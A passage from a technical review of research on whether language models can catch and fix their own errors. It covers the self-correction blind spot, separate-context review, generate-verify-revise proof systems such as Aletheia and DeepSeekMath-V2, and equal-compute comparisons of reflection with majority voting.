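If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error comes from the user and 20% when the error is its own, the blind spot is 1 − 20/80 = 75%. A value of zero means the model does equally well in both cases, and a negative value means it does better with its own errors. If the model never corrects the user's version, the paper sets the blind spot to zero.

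The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school maths solutions with a planted mistake, and 448 harder solutions with a real mistake made by a language model. The average blind spot across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. These models averaged 62.8% on tasks outside mathematics, such as logical deduction and tracking objects. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Because the measure compares two rates, a model that rarely corrects anything can have the same blind spot as one that usually corrects the user.

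Besides apparent authorship, the two conditions also differ in what the model can do next. A model that has just written "The answer is 3." can end its turn, but a model that finds the claim in a user's message has to start a reply. The paper acknowledges that its design can't separate the effects of these two differences, so it attributes the effect to "conversational role" rather than authorship. Reviewing an answer in a new call changes both, so this limitation affects the explanation of the result more than its practical use.

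Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average and more than doubled average accuracy. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost level with the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but did not use it. Adding one word was often enough to make them use it, even with the error still in their own turn.

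The paper traces the blind spot to training data. In ordinary fine-tuning sets, the median example contains no correction markers such as "wait" or "hold on". In two sets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,306 examples from the set with a median of 30 cut its blind spot by 76.0%. The blind spot shrank on mathematics problems even though most of the examples were not about mathematics, which suggests that the model learned a general habit of correction.

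The researcher also averaged the difference in internal activations between the two conditions for one Llama and one Qwen model, then subtracted it while the model processed an error in its own turn. The models then corrected more of their errors, whereas a random change of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it must work mainly through a different mechanism.

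Reasoning models, which train on many corrections, have a small or negative blind spot. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's traces had a blind spot of −3.1% and −5.0% on the two harder sets and 11.3% on the trivial one. Qwen3 models still have the blind spot when their thinking mode is off. The attribution argument for separate review is therefore weakest for reasoning models in thinking mode, although a long trace could still mislead them in other ways.

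The results for natural errors are much less encouraging. The paper also tested whether models could catch errors they had made and left uncorrected when the errors appeared in a user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The blind-spot formula is not useful here because accuracy in the model's own turn is zero by construction.

This is a lower bound on how many natural errors the models had the knowledge to catch, since a prompt that explicitly asked for a review might expose more. But it is the more relevant figure for judging whether a fresh presentation will reveal real mistakes. The 64.5% measures how much the correction of planted errors depends on where they appear, not the share of a model's own errors that a fresh call would find. Neither figure measures how often the models would wrongly reject a right answer.

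### A fresh session against the original one

*Cross-Context Review* more directly tested the effect of removing the working history. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, split equally among code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, such as a function that counted Saturdays as business days. The same model then reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions.

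The table gives the averages in per cent. Precision is the share of reported faults that match a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Reporting a real fault that nobody had planted therefore lowers the reviewer's precision.

| Review | Reviewer sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
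| Same session, one review | The full history | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session with the request | The request and the work | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). Its lead over the condition that also included the request narrowly missed significance. The first version of the paper reported an advantage over all three alternatives. A later audit found that most of the findings in one same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so the researcher could not confirm the model had produced them. If that run were included, all three differences would be significant.

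The fresh session's score also varied between runs, from 37.2% in the first to 25.0% in the second and 23.7% in the third, when it matched the repeated review. Someone who wants a second review should therefore probably get it in a fresh session, but there is no good evidence that a fresh session beats a single review in the original session.

Even the significant comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context, because the same-session reviews were in Korean and the fresh ones were in English, which may be the model's stronger language. But the scoring program matched keywords against Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have disadvantaged the English reviews. Planted errors are also a poor test of the supporting-context explanation, because the working session presumably contained no reasoning that led to them. A fairer test would use errors that the model had reached through its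 own reasoning.

### Systems that generate, verify and revise

Mathematical proofs can contain that kind of error, and separate review has had its most impressive results on them. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used one model as both solver and verifier. The solver writes a proof, then reviews and improves it. The verifier receives only the problem and the proof, with instructions not to repair the proof. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the proof doesn't establish it. An optional step removes mistaken complaints from the list, and the solver then revises the proof.

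The system accepts a proof only after it passes the verifier five times. If the verifier misses an error with probability m on each independent check, it misses the error all five times with probability m⁵, or 0.24% when m = 0.3. However, a correct proof that passes 90% of individual checks would pass all five only 59% of the time. Repetition also doesn't help with an error that the verifier never detects.

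The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. The same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when the evaluation group MathArena gave each one 32 attempts at every problem and had it choose its best. MathArena also ran the system on a university competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with it and 57.7% alone.

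Separate verification is only one possible cause of these large gains. Gemini nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft, and Huang and Yang say that the self-improvement step gives it a second budget, so the solver could have improved just by thinking for longer. Huang and Yang also have no measurements of the verifier's error rate, only their impression that it seldom misses a critical error.

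Aletheia, which Google DeepMind introduced in February 2026, has a similar design. A generator writes a solution, a verifier examines it, and a reviser repairs it if necessary. The cycle continues until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit. If it reaches the limit, it can admit that it found no solution.

In the results first published that month, Aletheia scored 95.1% on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 olympiad-style proof problems graded by human experts. It returned solutions to 29 of them. On FutureMath Basic, Google DeepMind's internal set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems. More than 82% of those solutions were correct, so it solved roughly half of the full set. Because it left the other problems unanswered instead of guessing, users see far fewer wrong answers.

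Aletheia did better than Gemini Deep Think, a Google model that explores several lines of thought in parallel, on both sets and at every level of compute that Feng and colleagues tested. Both systems used the same base model. But they also differed in prompting and revision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separation. To measure that effect, one would give the verifier the same prompt with and without the generator's thinking trace and keep the rest of the system fixed.

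Another comparison has selection bias. Aletheia had correctly solved 13 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Deep Think solved eight of them with the same base model and about twice the compute. But the comparison included only problems that Aletheia had solved, so Deep Think could at best have tied. A second run of Aletheia might also have missed some.

The full Erdős trial shows that a verifier can miss many errors. Aletheia tried 700 problems that a public database listed as open and returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear judgement on 200 of these and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 technically correct solutions, only 13 answered the question Erdős meant. The other 50 were valid proofs of an unintended and often trivial reading of the problem.

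A verifier can look excellent on olympiad problems and poor on open questions without getting any worse at checking. Let s be the share of candidate proofs that are right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right proof, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted proofs that are right is then

st / (st + (1 − s)f).

Suppose t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. If 80% of the candidates are right, then 97% of the accepted proofs are right. If only 5% of the candidates are right, then only 32% of the accepted proofs are. Errors in research proofs are probably also harder to spot, and the Erdős trial used an older and weaker base model than the olympiad test.

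Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. Feng and colleagues ran it twice, each time with a different base model. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged nine of the 12 solutions correct. One of the other three had a critical flaw but had passed the verifier. The system is evidently good at returning nothing when it has no proof, but the solutions it approves still need checking.

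### When the reviewer is the same model

A new call removes the old reasoning but keeps the same trained weights, so the reviewer may be prone to the same mistakes as the solver. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, report this problem in their earliest attempts at an open-source system for research proofs. The same model wrote and checked the proofs in separate calls, and the verifier often missed subtle flaws even though it did not see the prover's thinking. They also report that when a single session does both jobs, it tends to approve its own argument, which they call context contamination. They give no figures for either observation.

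They responded by making verification more independent and more structured. The verifier sees only the problem and the finished proof. It first compares the statement proved with the original problem word by word, to guard against the misreading that spoiled many of Aletheia's Erdős solutions. It also checks that the proof is complete, that each cited theorem exists and is stated accurately, and that the steps together establish the result. Only proofs that pass these checks have their logic examined in detail. An optional mode uses models from different companies as provers and verifiers.

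In runs with GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians confirmed all 17. This is an excellent record, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong in the long run, 17 correct ones in a row would occur about one time in twenty. An and colleagues do not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were right.

GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked these proofs. The staged checks may therefore have done more to overcome the same-model bias than a change of model, or the newer model may have been a better judge. The researchers removed several components one at a time on two problems to see what each contributes, but they did not remove the separate context.

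*When Does a Second Model Help?* tested the effect of changing the reviewing model, using the 30 pieces of work from *Cross-Context Review*. GPT-5.4 did not review Claude's work significantly better than Claude did in a fresh session. But the two models found partly different errors. One review from each caught 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. The mixed pair's advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was not significant, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

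Two versions of one model can also complement each other when they are trained differently. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a system from three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one fine-tuned on proofs and reviews, and one trained further with reinforcement learning. For the last version, they largely followed the reward design of *DeepSeekMath-V2* but dropped its reward for self-evaluation and used separate calls to judge proofs.

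The researchers compared several acceptance rules on 300 proofs, which each version judged eight times. They counted a proof as right if an outside jury of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave it full marks. The set has an unusually high number of difficult proofs with high scores, so the percentages are useful only for comparing the rules.

| Verifier | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
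|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both specialised versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Both specialised versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |

The fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them, while the general release rejected only two. Moshkov and colleagues chose the unanimous rule even though it rejects four correct proofs out of five. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search, whereas a correct proof that fails the test usually stays in the pool for revision and may still become the final submission.

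Even when the versions agreed unanimously, they could share an error. One proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, yet all three versions gave it full marks in all eight judgements. The outside jury gave it zero, so in this case different models caught an error that models related to the solver had missed.

At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system scored 30 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, but its own verifier and the outside jury had both estimated about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave each proof one point. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that model-based verifiers share, which in this case affected models from four companies.

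## Reflection as a use of test-time compute

A model could use the tokens it uses for reflection in other ways, most obviously to attempt the problem again. Whether reflection is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it helps compared with other uses of the same compute.

### Sequential and parallel compute

Compute is sequential when later work builds on earlier work, as in a longer thinking trace or a revised answer. It is parallel when the model makes several independent attempts and a vote or a grader picks the final answer. On the pens problem, a sequential system might get 156, criticise it and try again. A parallel system might get 166, 156 and 166, and return 166.

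A model can use reflection to guide its next attempt, by working out what went wrong and then revising. This can happen in any of the three arrangements. It can also use reflection to read several finished answers and pick one.

A system that chooses from several candidates can fail because none of them is right or because it picks a wrong one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write this as

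P(final answer right) = P(some candidate is right) × P(the system picks a right one, given that there is one).

The first factor is called coverage. Extra attempts raise coverage, but they don't help with choosing among the answers. A vote picks the right answer only if that answer is the most common one.

Parallel attempts can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest, whereas the delays of sequential attempts add up. Sequential attempts also take more compute per token, because the model processes a longer context for each one.

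### What a fair comparison requires

*Self-Refine* makes seven model calls when it runs three rounds of criticism and revision. If its last answer is better than its first, the improvement may come from the criticism or just from making seven calls instead of one. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) argues that the method should be compared with a vote among seven independent attempts.

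Voting over several attempts can raise accuracy much more than reflection does. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each attempt at every problem, and its wrong attempts all give the same wrong answer. A vote over seven attempts is then right 71% of the time, while one round of reflection that fixes one wrong answer in ten and spoils one right answer in fifty reaches only 62.8%. But if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the same vote lowers accuracy to 29%.

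Mirzaei measures compute by counting every token the model writes, including critiques and reflections. This is more precise than counting calls, since a critique may be much shorter than a solution. For each question, he generates 16 independent solutions, then repeatedly draws smaller groups from them to plot the accuracy of voting against the number of tokens used. A reflection method is worth using only if it is more accurate than voting with the same number of tokens.

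Output tokens are also a biased measure. They favour reflection because the count leaves out the earlier answers that a reviser has to reread. Yang and colleagues include the cost of input tokens and report the total in dollars. Voting has the advantage when the measure is waiting time.

### From trained revision to "Wait"

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared revision with independent attempts, using the same number of answers for each. Prompting alone did not produce useful revisions, so they fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. On the MATH benchmark, a chain of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts.

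That result depends on how the system chose its final answer. The training examples had only wrong answers in the context, and the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next revision. Snell and colleagues therefore used a vote or a trained verifier to pick the best answer from the whole chain, which made a bad revision less likely to spoil the final answer.

The best split between revisions and fresh starts depended on the difficulty of the question. With 128 answers per question, the model did best on easy questions by only revising, and on hard ones by mixing revisions with fresh starts. The first answer to an easy question is usually close to correct and needs a small fix, while a hard question may need a different approach. By choosing the mix for each level of difficulty, Snell and colleagues could beat independent attempts with as little as a quarter of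 the compute, for instance with 64 answers instead of 256. This comparison leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which they sampled 2,048 answers to every question.

The study also compared extra test-time compute with a larger model. On easy and medium questions, the small model with extra compute could beat a model about 14 times its size for the same total computation. On the hardest questions, or when a model will answer many queries over its lifetime, the larger model was usually the better use of compute.

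In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (January 2025) introduced a much simpler way to lengthen mixed reflection. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 reasoning traces, then used software to control the length of its thinking, a method they call budget forcing. The software shortens a trace by inserting the marker that ends the thinking phase, and lengthens it by blocking that marker and appending "Wait". In their example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question and finds three.

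Budget forcing raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. Appending "Wait" twice gained one problem on AIME and none on MATH500. On GPQA Diamond, "Hmm" and "Alternatively" did as well as "Wait". The gains flattened after about six extensions, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into loops.

Muennighoff and colleagues expected sequential compute to work better than parallel compute, and they took it as confirmation that a vote over 64 answers from the original Qwen model did not match s1. But only s1 had received the extra fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the compute was spent. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also attributes most of the rise in s1's accuracy with trace length to the cap on length. Cutting a trace short lowers accuracy, so a graph that starts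 with heavily shortened traces will slope upwards even if extending traces past the model's natural stopping point achieves nothing. Past that point, s1's results were erratic, improving with the fourth "Wait" and getting worse with the fifth.

### Longer traces and wrong answers

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer traces improve accuracy. They sampled five solutions to each question from R1, smaller models fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and two other open reasoning models, QwQ and LIMO. The longest solutions were about twice as long as the shortest but not consistently more accurate. When a model solved a question in some samples but not others, its correct solutions were shorter on average.

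That doesn't prove the extra length did harm, since attempts that start badly may run longer. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar pattern in s1.

Zeng and colleagues obtained the stronger evidence by making models keep reasoning after they had answered. They removed the final answer, appended "Wait" or "Alternatively", and repeated this for 40 steps on 90 AIME problems. QwQ and the smallest R1-trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got steadily worse. LIMO and the R1-trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved at first and then fluctuated, so stopping early would have kept most of their gains. The share of answers that changed from wrong to right stayed below 10% for every model. When the first answer was wrong, the 32-billion-parameter R1-trained model kept it 72% of the time.

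For the same number of tokens, independent attempts gave much better coverage than revisions, even though a chain of revisions counted as correct if any of its answers was right. Voting over 16 attempts instead of two raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME from 59.8% to 72.9%. Two attempts that disagree can't produce a majority, so 59.8% is roughly the accuracy of a single answer.

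These experiments push a model past the point where it would have stopped, so they provide little evidence about the reflection it writes on its own, which may well be more useful. Muennighoff and colleagues had hoped that budget forcing would work better on models trained with reinforcement learning, but *Budget Internalization* (2026) found no such benefit in models trained that way under a fixed token budget. These models become more accurate within that budget but gain less from a larger one. Appending "Wait" made a trained model use more tokens without restoring the benefit of a larger budget.

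### Equal-cost tests in 2026

Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500. No method he tried was reliably better than voting with the same amount of compute. In ten of the 36 comparisons, the method was reliably worse than voting, though only two of these results held after correction for multiple comparisons. All ten involved the model inspecting its own output, and voting did better in all 18 comparisons of that kind.

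Model size mattered when reflection was used to choose among answers. Mirzaei had the model pick the best of eight solutions, then took a vote over the same eight, so the two methods differed only in the last step. Voting was better by 8.0 and 11.3 points on the two tests for the smallest model, but by a statistically insignificant 2.0 and 1.3 points for the largest. Revision did not catch up in the same way, and at 7 billion parameters, *Self-Refine* and a version of *Reflexion* that always reflects still scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting.

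Mirzaei had to force *Reflexion* to run its reflection step because the smallest model rated all its own answers correct. Without this, the loop never ran and the method produced a single ordinary answer. When using such a method, it is worth checking how often the reflection step runs.

For code, *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) suggests why seeing a failed attempt can be a disadvantage. Small models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same program again. Written reflection reduced this copying but didn't remove it. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reflection's solve rate was 6.1 points lower than that of fresh attempts, and it used 5.5 times the output tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter model, reflection matched fresh attempts but used 2.5 times the tokens. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls such repeated answers "attractors"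 and considers them a common failure of sequential methods in general. It also says that no earlier work had shown sequential methods to produce better answers than parallel ones in models not specially trained for them.

However, at least one sequential method can beat ordinary voting at matched compute, according to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), which attributes the result to Sharma and Chopra (2025). Their method also votes, but takes the model's uncertainty into account, so the gain may come partly from better voting. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found no strategy that was always best, after generating more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models of up to 235 billion parameters.

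Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence on current reasoning models. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next 60 maths problems and 100 programming problems and counted the cost of every call. To revise, the model criticised its answer, then kept it or wrote a new one. When there were two answers, the system took a vote for maths problems and, for programming problems, ran the programs on public test examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent and average cost per problem in US cents.

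| Model and task | One answer | Two answers | Three answers, model picks | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, maths | 76.7 (5.1) | 78.3 (9.8) | 86.7 (17.6) | 80.0 (9.6) |
| V4.1 Flash, programming | 99.0 (1.3) | 99.0 (2.7) | 96.0 (7.7) | 98.0 (1.7) |
| Qwen3-Next, maths | 51.7 (4.8) | 51.7 (9.1) | 50.0 (15.6) | 50.0 (5.9) |
| Qwen3-Next, programming | 76.0 (1.9) | 82.0 (3.8) | 75.0 (8.0) | 76.0 (2.5) |

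Revision changed the number of problems solved by at most two. V4.1 Flash solved two more maths problems with revision, at almost twice the cost. It solved one more with a vote between two answers, even though such a vote returns the first answer when the two disagree, which amounts to using a single answer. A difference of this size therefore means very little. Revision was fairly cheap because the model often kept its answer and wrote nothing new.

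Reflection hurt performance on tasks that require many actions in simulated apps. When V4.1 Flash reviewed its progress after every two turns, its success rate fell from 48.7% to 34.4%, and the cost per task rose by half. Actions in these tasks can have lasting effects, so the effects of bad advice may be harder to undo than a bad revision of a proof.

The results for choosing among answers are more encouraging than the table suggests. Across five models, the system submitted 376 correct programs out of 500 when a model picked from three candidates. In many of the failures the model returned no usable choice, and keeping the first candidate in those cases raised the total to 437. Picking the program that passed the most public examples gave 453, at lower cost. In maths, where there was no program to run, a model's choice with the same fallback got 186 of 292 right and a vote got 182. So a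 current model chooses about as well as a vote in maths, but running candidate programs on public examples works better than asking a model to choose between them.

Another option is to spend the money on a stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, solved 95.0% of the maths problems for 10.3 cents each. V4.1 Flash did not match that score with any method, and having V4.1 Flash pick from three answers cost more.

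### When finding the error pays off

The tests that make reflection look like a poor use of compute mostly use problems that independent attempts solve fairly often. If a model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, voting is useless, and learning from failures could matter much more. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (July 2026), Wolf, Wies and Shashua worked out when learning from failures should help. Their theory applies most directly to mixed reflection, because all the failed attempts stay in the context.

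They treat a solution as a path of n steps, with at most W options at each step. After a failed attempt, reflection names one step as wrong, and the model becomes less likely to take that step again. If ℓ₀ is the score the model originally gives the step, which determines its probability, the new score is

ℓ = ℓ₀ − η × (number of times reflection has named the step).

Each time the model identifies a step as wrong, the step's odds are multiplied by e^(−η). This also makes every path that continues from that step less likely, so catching an early error helps far more than catching a late one. With 20 steps and three options at each, a wrong first step has 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, possible continuations, while ruling out a wrong last step removes only one path.

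In an idealised case, one of the three options at each of the 20 steps is right, and the model picks it with probability 0.7. The whole solution is then right with probability 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, so the model needs about 1,250 independent attempts on average. If each failure instead reveals the first wrong choice and rules it out, there are only 2 × 20 = 40 possible first errors, and the model needs at most 41 attempts. If it also resumes just before each error, and the two wrong options at each step are equally likely, it needs about eight attempts on average.

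If reflection can instead find errors only in the last ten steps, the first ten must all be correct by chance, which happens in 2.8% of attempts, or one in 35. The table shows how the average number of attempts grows with the length of the problem.

| Steps | Independent attempts | Errors found only in the second half | First error always found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | at least 6 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1,250 | at least 35 | 8 |
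| 40 | 1.6 million | at least 1,250 | 15 |

Late reflection helps in this example, but the number of attempts still grows exponentially. In a related result, Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection identifies only errors in the second half until it has eliminated them all, and every wrong path keeps branching, the chance of a right first step doesn't improve during the first 2^(n/2) failed attempts. For 20 steps, that is 1,024 attempts. They conclude that late reflection has no asymptotic advantage over independent attempts, meaning that it doesn't change the exponential growth.

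Their positive result allows for imperfect reflection. Let p be the chance that reflection finds the first error, once that error has occurred m times. Let γ be the smallest chance the model gives to continuing correctly from a correct partial solution, and δ the acceptable risk of failure. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of attempts needed is then at most on the order of

nWm + (nW / pη) log(1/γ) + (1/p²) log(1/δ).

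This is polynomial in n, whereas the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially. The idealised case has p = 1, m = 0 and a very large η.

The result rests on strong assumptions. The model must give every necessary step some chance, find the first error reasonably often, act on what it finds, and never resume from a point it has already identified as wrong. The process also stops as soon as a correct solution appears, which requires a way to recognise one. The theory therefore addresses coverage, meaning whether any attempt is correct, but not how to choose among attempts. It also counts attempts rather than tokens, which leaves out the added compute of reading a longer history on each new attempt.

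Some departures from these assumptions are manageable. If reflection wrongly rejects each correct step at most d times, the compute required grows only in proportion to d. Detecting errors late adds more. If reflection can be up to D steps late, the main term in the compute required grows by a factor of 1 + W + … + W^D, where W is the number of options per step. With three options per step, the factor is 13 for a delay of up to two steps and 364 for a delay of up to five. Encouraging a step that turns out to be wrong also lowers the chance of success.

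Wolf and colleagues tested parts of the theory. In artificial search trees with three options per step and reflection they programmed themselves, the number of attempts grew as predicted for both early and late reflection. This confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about language models. They also planted one calculation error in arithmetic chains and equation solutions, and asked a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to find it. The model often named the exact step where the error occurred, and sometimes named a later one. However, a wrong calculation in a short chain is about the easiest early error to find, and much easier than a misreading of the problem.

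A more realistic test used AIME 2025 traces from two small R1-trained models, cut at intervals of about 1,000 tokens, and measured how often the model reached the right answer from each cut. The rate generally rose in successful traces, with some setbacks, and stayed low and fluctuated in unsuccessful ones. Most self-corrections changed the rate very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit many less precise accounts of reasoning.

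The most informative test found that models often return to ideas they have rejected, contrary to the assumption being tested. With ordinary random sampling, the model resumed from a point it had already rejected in 48% of failed traces at 1.5 billion parameters, 38% at 7 billion and 28% at 14 billion. When the model always took its most probable token, the shares were 83%, 52% and 44%. These loops resemble the repeated programs and "attractors" in the equal-cost tests, and may explain why reflection does so badly there. They also become less common as models grow, so results from small models may understate what reflection can do in large ones.

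Another way to catch errors early is to check each step before the model builds on it. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained verifier for this. The model proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with a probability that depends on whether the step seems correct and likely to lead to a right answer. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, with higher-scoring steps more likely to be picked. The choice is random because a search that relies too heavily on an imperfect verifier can end up selecting steps that the verifier wrongly scores highly. The system builds several solutions independently this way and takes a vote.

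The method was more accurate on average than voting alone and than several other ways of using a verifier, on tests of mathematics, science, common sense and logic. But Fadeeva and colleagues measure compute by the number of tokens the model writes, which leaves out the compute used by the main verifier. That verifier has 7 billion parameters, while the models it guides have 1.5 to 4 billion.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 at answering time

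DeepSeekMath-V2, the proof-writing model whose training rewarded honest self-evaluation, can use large amounts of both kinds of compute. Shao and colleagues first tested sequential refinement on the 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model writes a proof with a self-analysis, which is marked reflection. If it gives itself less than full marks, it receives its previous output in a new prompt and tries to fix the faults it found. It stops when it gives itself full marks or after eight attempts.

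One reason for the extra attempts is that a single attempt is limited to 128,000 tokens. On hard problems, the model often identified its proof as invalid but had too few tokens left to fix it. Eight attempts allow up to about a million tokens.

Shao and colleagues ran 32 such sequences for each problem, or up to 256 calls. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as they raised the limit from one attempt to eight. This shows that the model can use the extra compute. An equal-compute test would instead compare eight sequential attempts with the best of eight independent proofs, chosen by the model's own scores. The quality scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier, so a flaw it tends to miss would not have counted against a proof.

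For the hardest problems, the search is much larger. It starts with 64 independent proofs and 64 separate analyses of each. In every round, the system selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring analyses that report faults. The model writes a new proof from each pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 rounds. The analyses come from separate calls, so this stage uses separate-context review, much as Aletheia does. The same trained model writes and checks all the proofs.

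The start takes 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,160 model calls, to write 64 proofs and analyze each one 64 times. Each round adds 512 proofs. If each new proof also gets 64 analyses, as the stopping rule implies, a round takes 512 + 512 × 64 = 33,280 calls. A problem that goes through all 16 rounds would then need 536,640 calls, 8,256 to write proofs and the rest to check them. Problems that end early need far fewer.

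This search produced the model's five solutions at the 2025 Olympiad and its 118 points on the Putnam. At the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of the six problems and got partial credit for another. Each problem it solved completely had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On IMO-ProofBench, the model beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal version of Deep Think on the 30 easier problems and came close to it on the 30 harder ones.

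Passing 64 checks is hard, but a search this large gives flawed proofs many chances to pass by luck. Suppose the verifier misses a subtle flaw 90% of the time, independently on each check. A proof with that flaw would pass all 64 checks about once in 850 tries, so among 8,256 such proofs about ten would pass. Human experts graded the final proofs, so the competition results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

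The full budget would also be enough to write 8,256 independent proofs and check each one 64 times. Shao and colleagues do not report a comparison with this alternative, so their results show that the whole system works but not how much of its success comes from revising proofs to fix their faults.

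## How often reflection changes the answer

Many experiments on test-time compute made a model continue after it would have stopped. Researchers can also count how often reflection changes the answer in ordinary thinking traces. This evidence concerns mixed reflection, most of which leaves the answer unchanged, but the rest is more useful than the published percentages suggest.

### Counting candidate answers

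*First Try Matters* (Kang et al., October 2025) contains the most detailed count of how often reflection changes the answer. It covers 3,427 outputs from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier American competition), Olympiad Bench and MATH500. Each model attempted each of the 60 AIME problems 32 times.

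A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each problem with the numbered lines of the trace and listed every line that gave an answer. It was instructed not to solve the problem or judge the answer, though it could carry out a trivial last step such as reducing a fraction. A program marked each candidate answer right or wrong, and Kang and colleagues sorted each reflection by comparing the candidate before it with the one after it. If a trace for the pens problem gives the answers 156, 156, 166 and 166, the first reflection is confirmatory, the second corrective and the third confirmatory. A reflection can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another.

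Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and mostly fewer than 2% were corrective. The text after the first candidate took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. (The token counts in the paper's appendix imply a somewhat lower range, 15% to 41%.)

Four people checked 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94% of them. They saw only lines that the extractor had selected, so their check doesn't measure how many candidates the extractor missed.

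### What "under 2%" means

This figure is the share of all reflections that correct an answer, and most reflections follow an answer that is already right. Reflection can therefore fix more than 2% of mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 outputs with five reflections each, and 20 of its first answers are wrong. If reflection fixes four of those 20, it has fixed a fifth of the errors, but only four of the 500 reflections, or 0.8%, are corrective.

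The accuracy figures give a better idea of the repair rate. By the accuracy balance, c, the chance that reflection fixes a wrong answer, is at least the accuracy gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. Qwen3-8B went from 81.2% on its first answers to 84.7% on its final ones, so it fixed at least 3.5 of every 18.8 wrong answers, or 19%. Across the eight models, this minimum ranges from 7% to 19%. These rates are modest for so many tokens, but they are several times what "under 2%" suggests.

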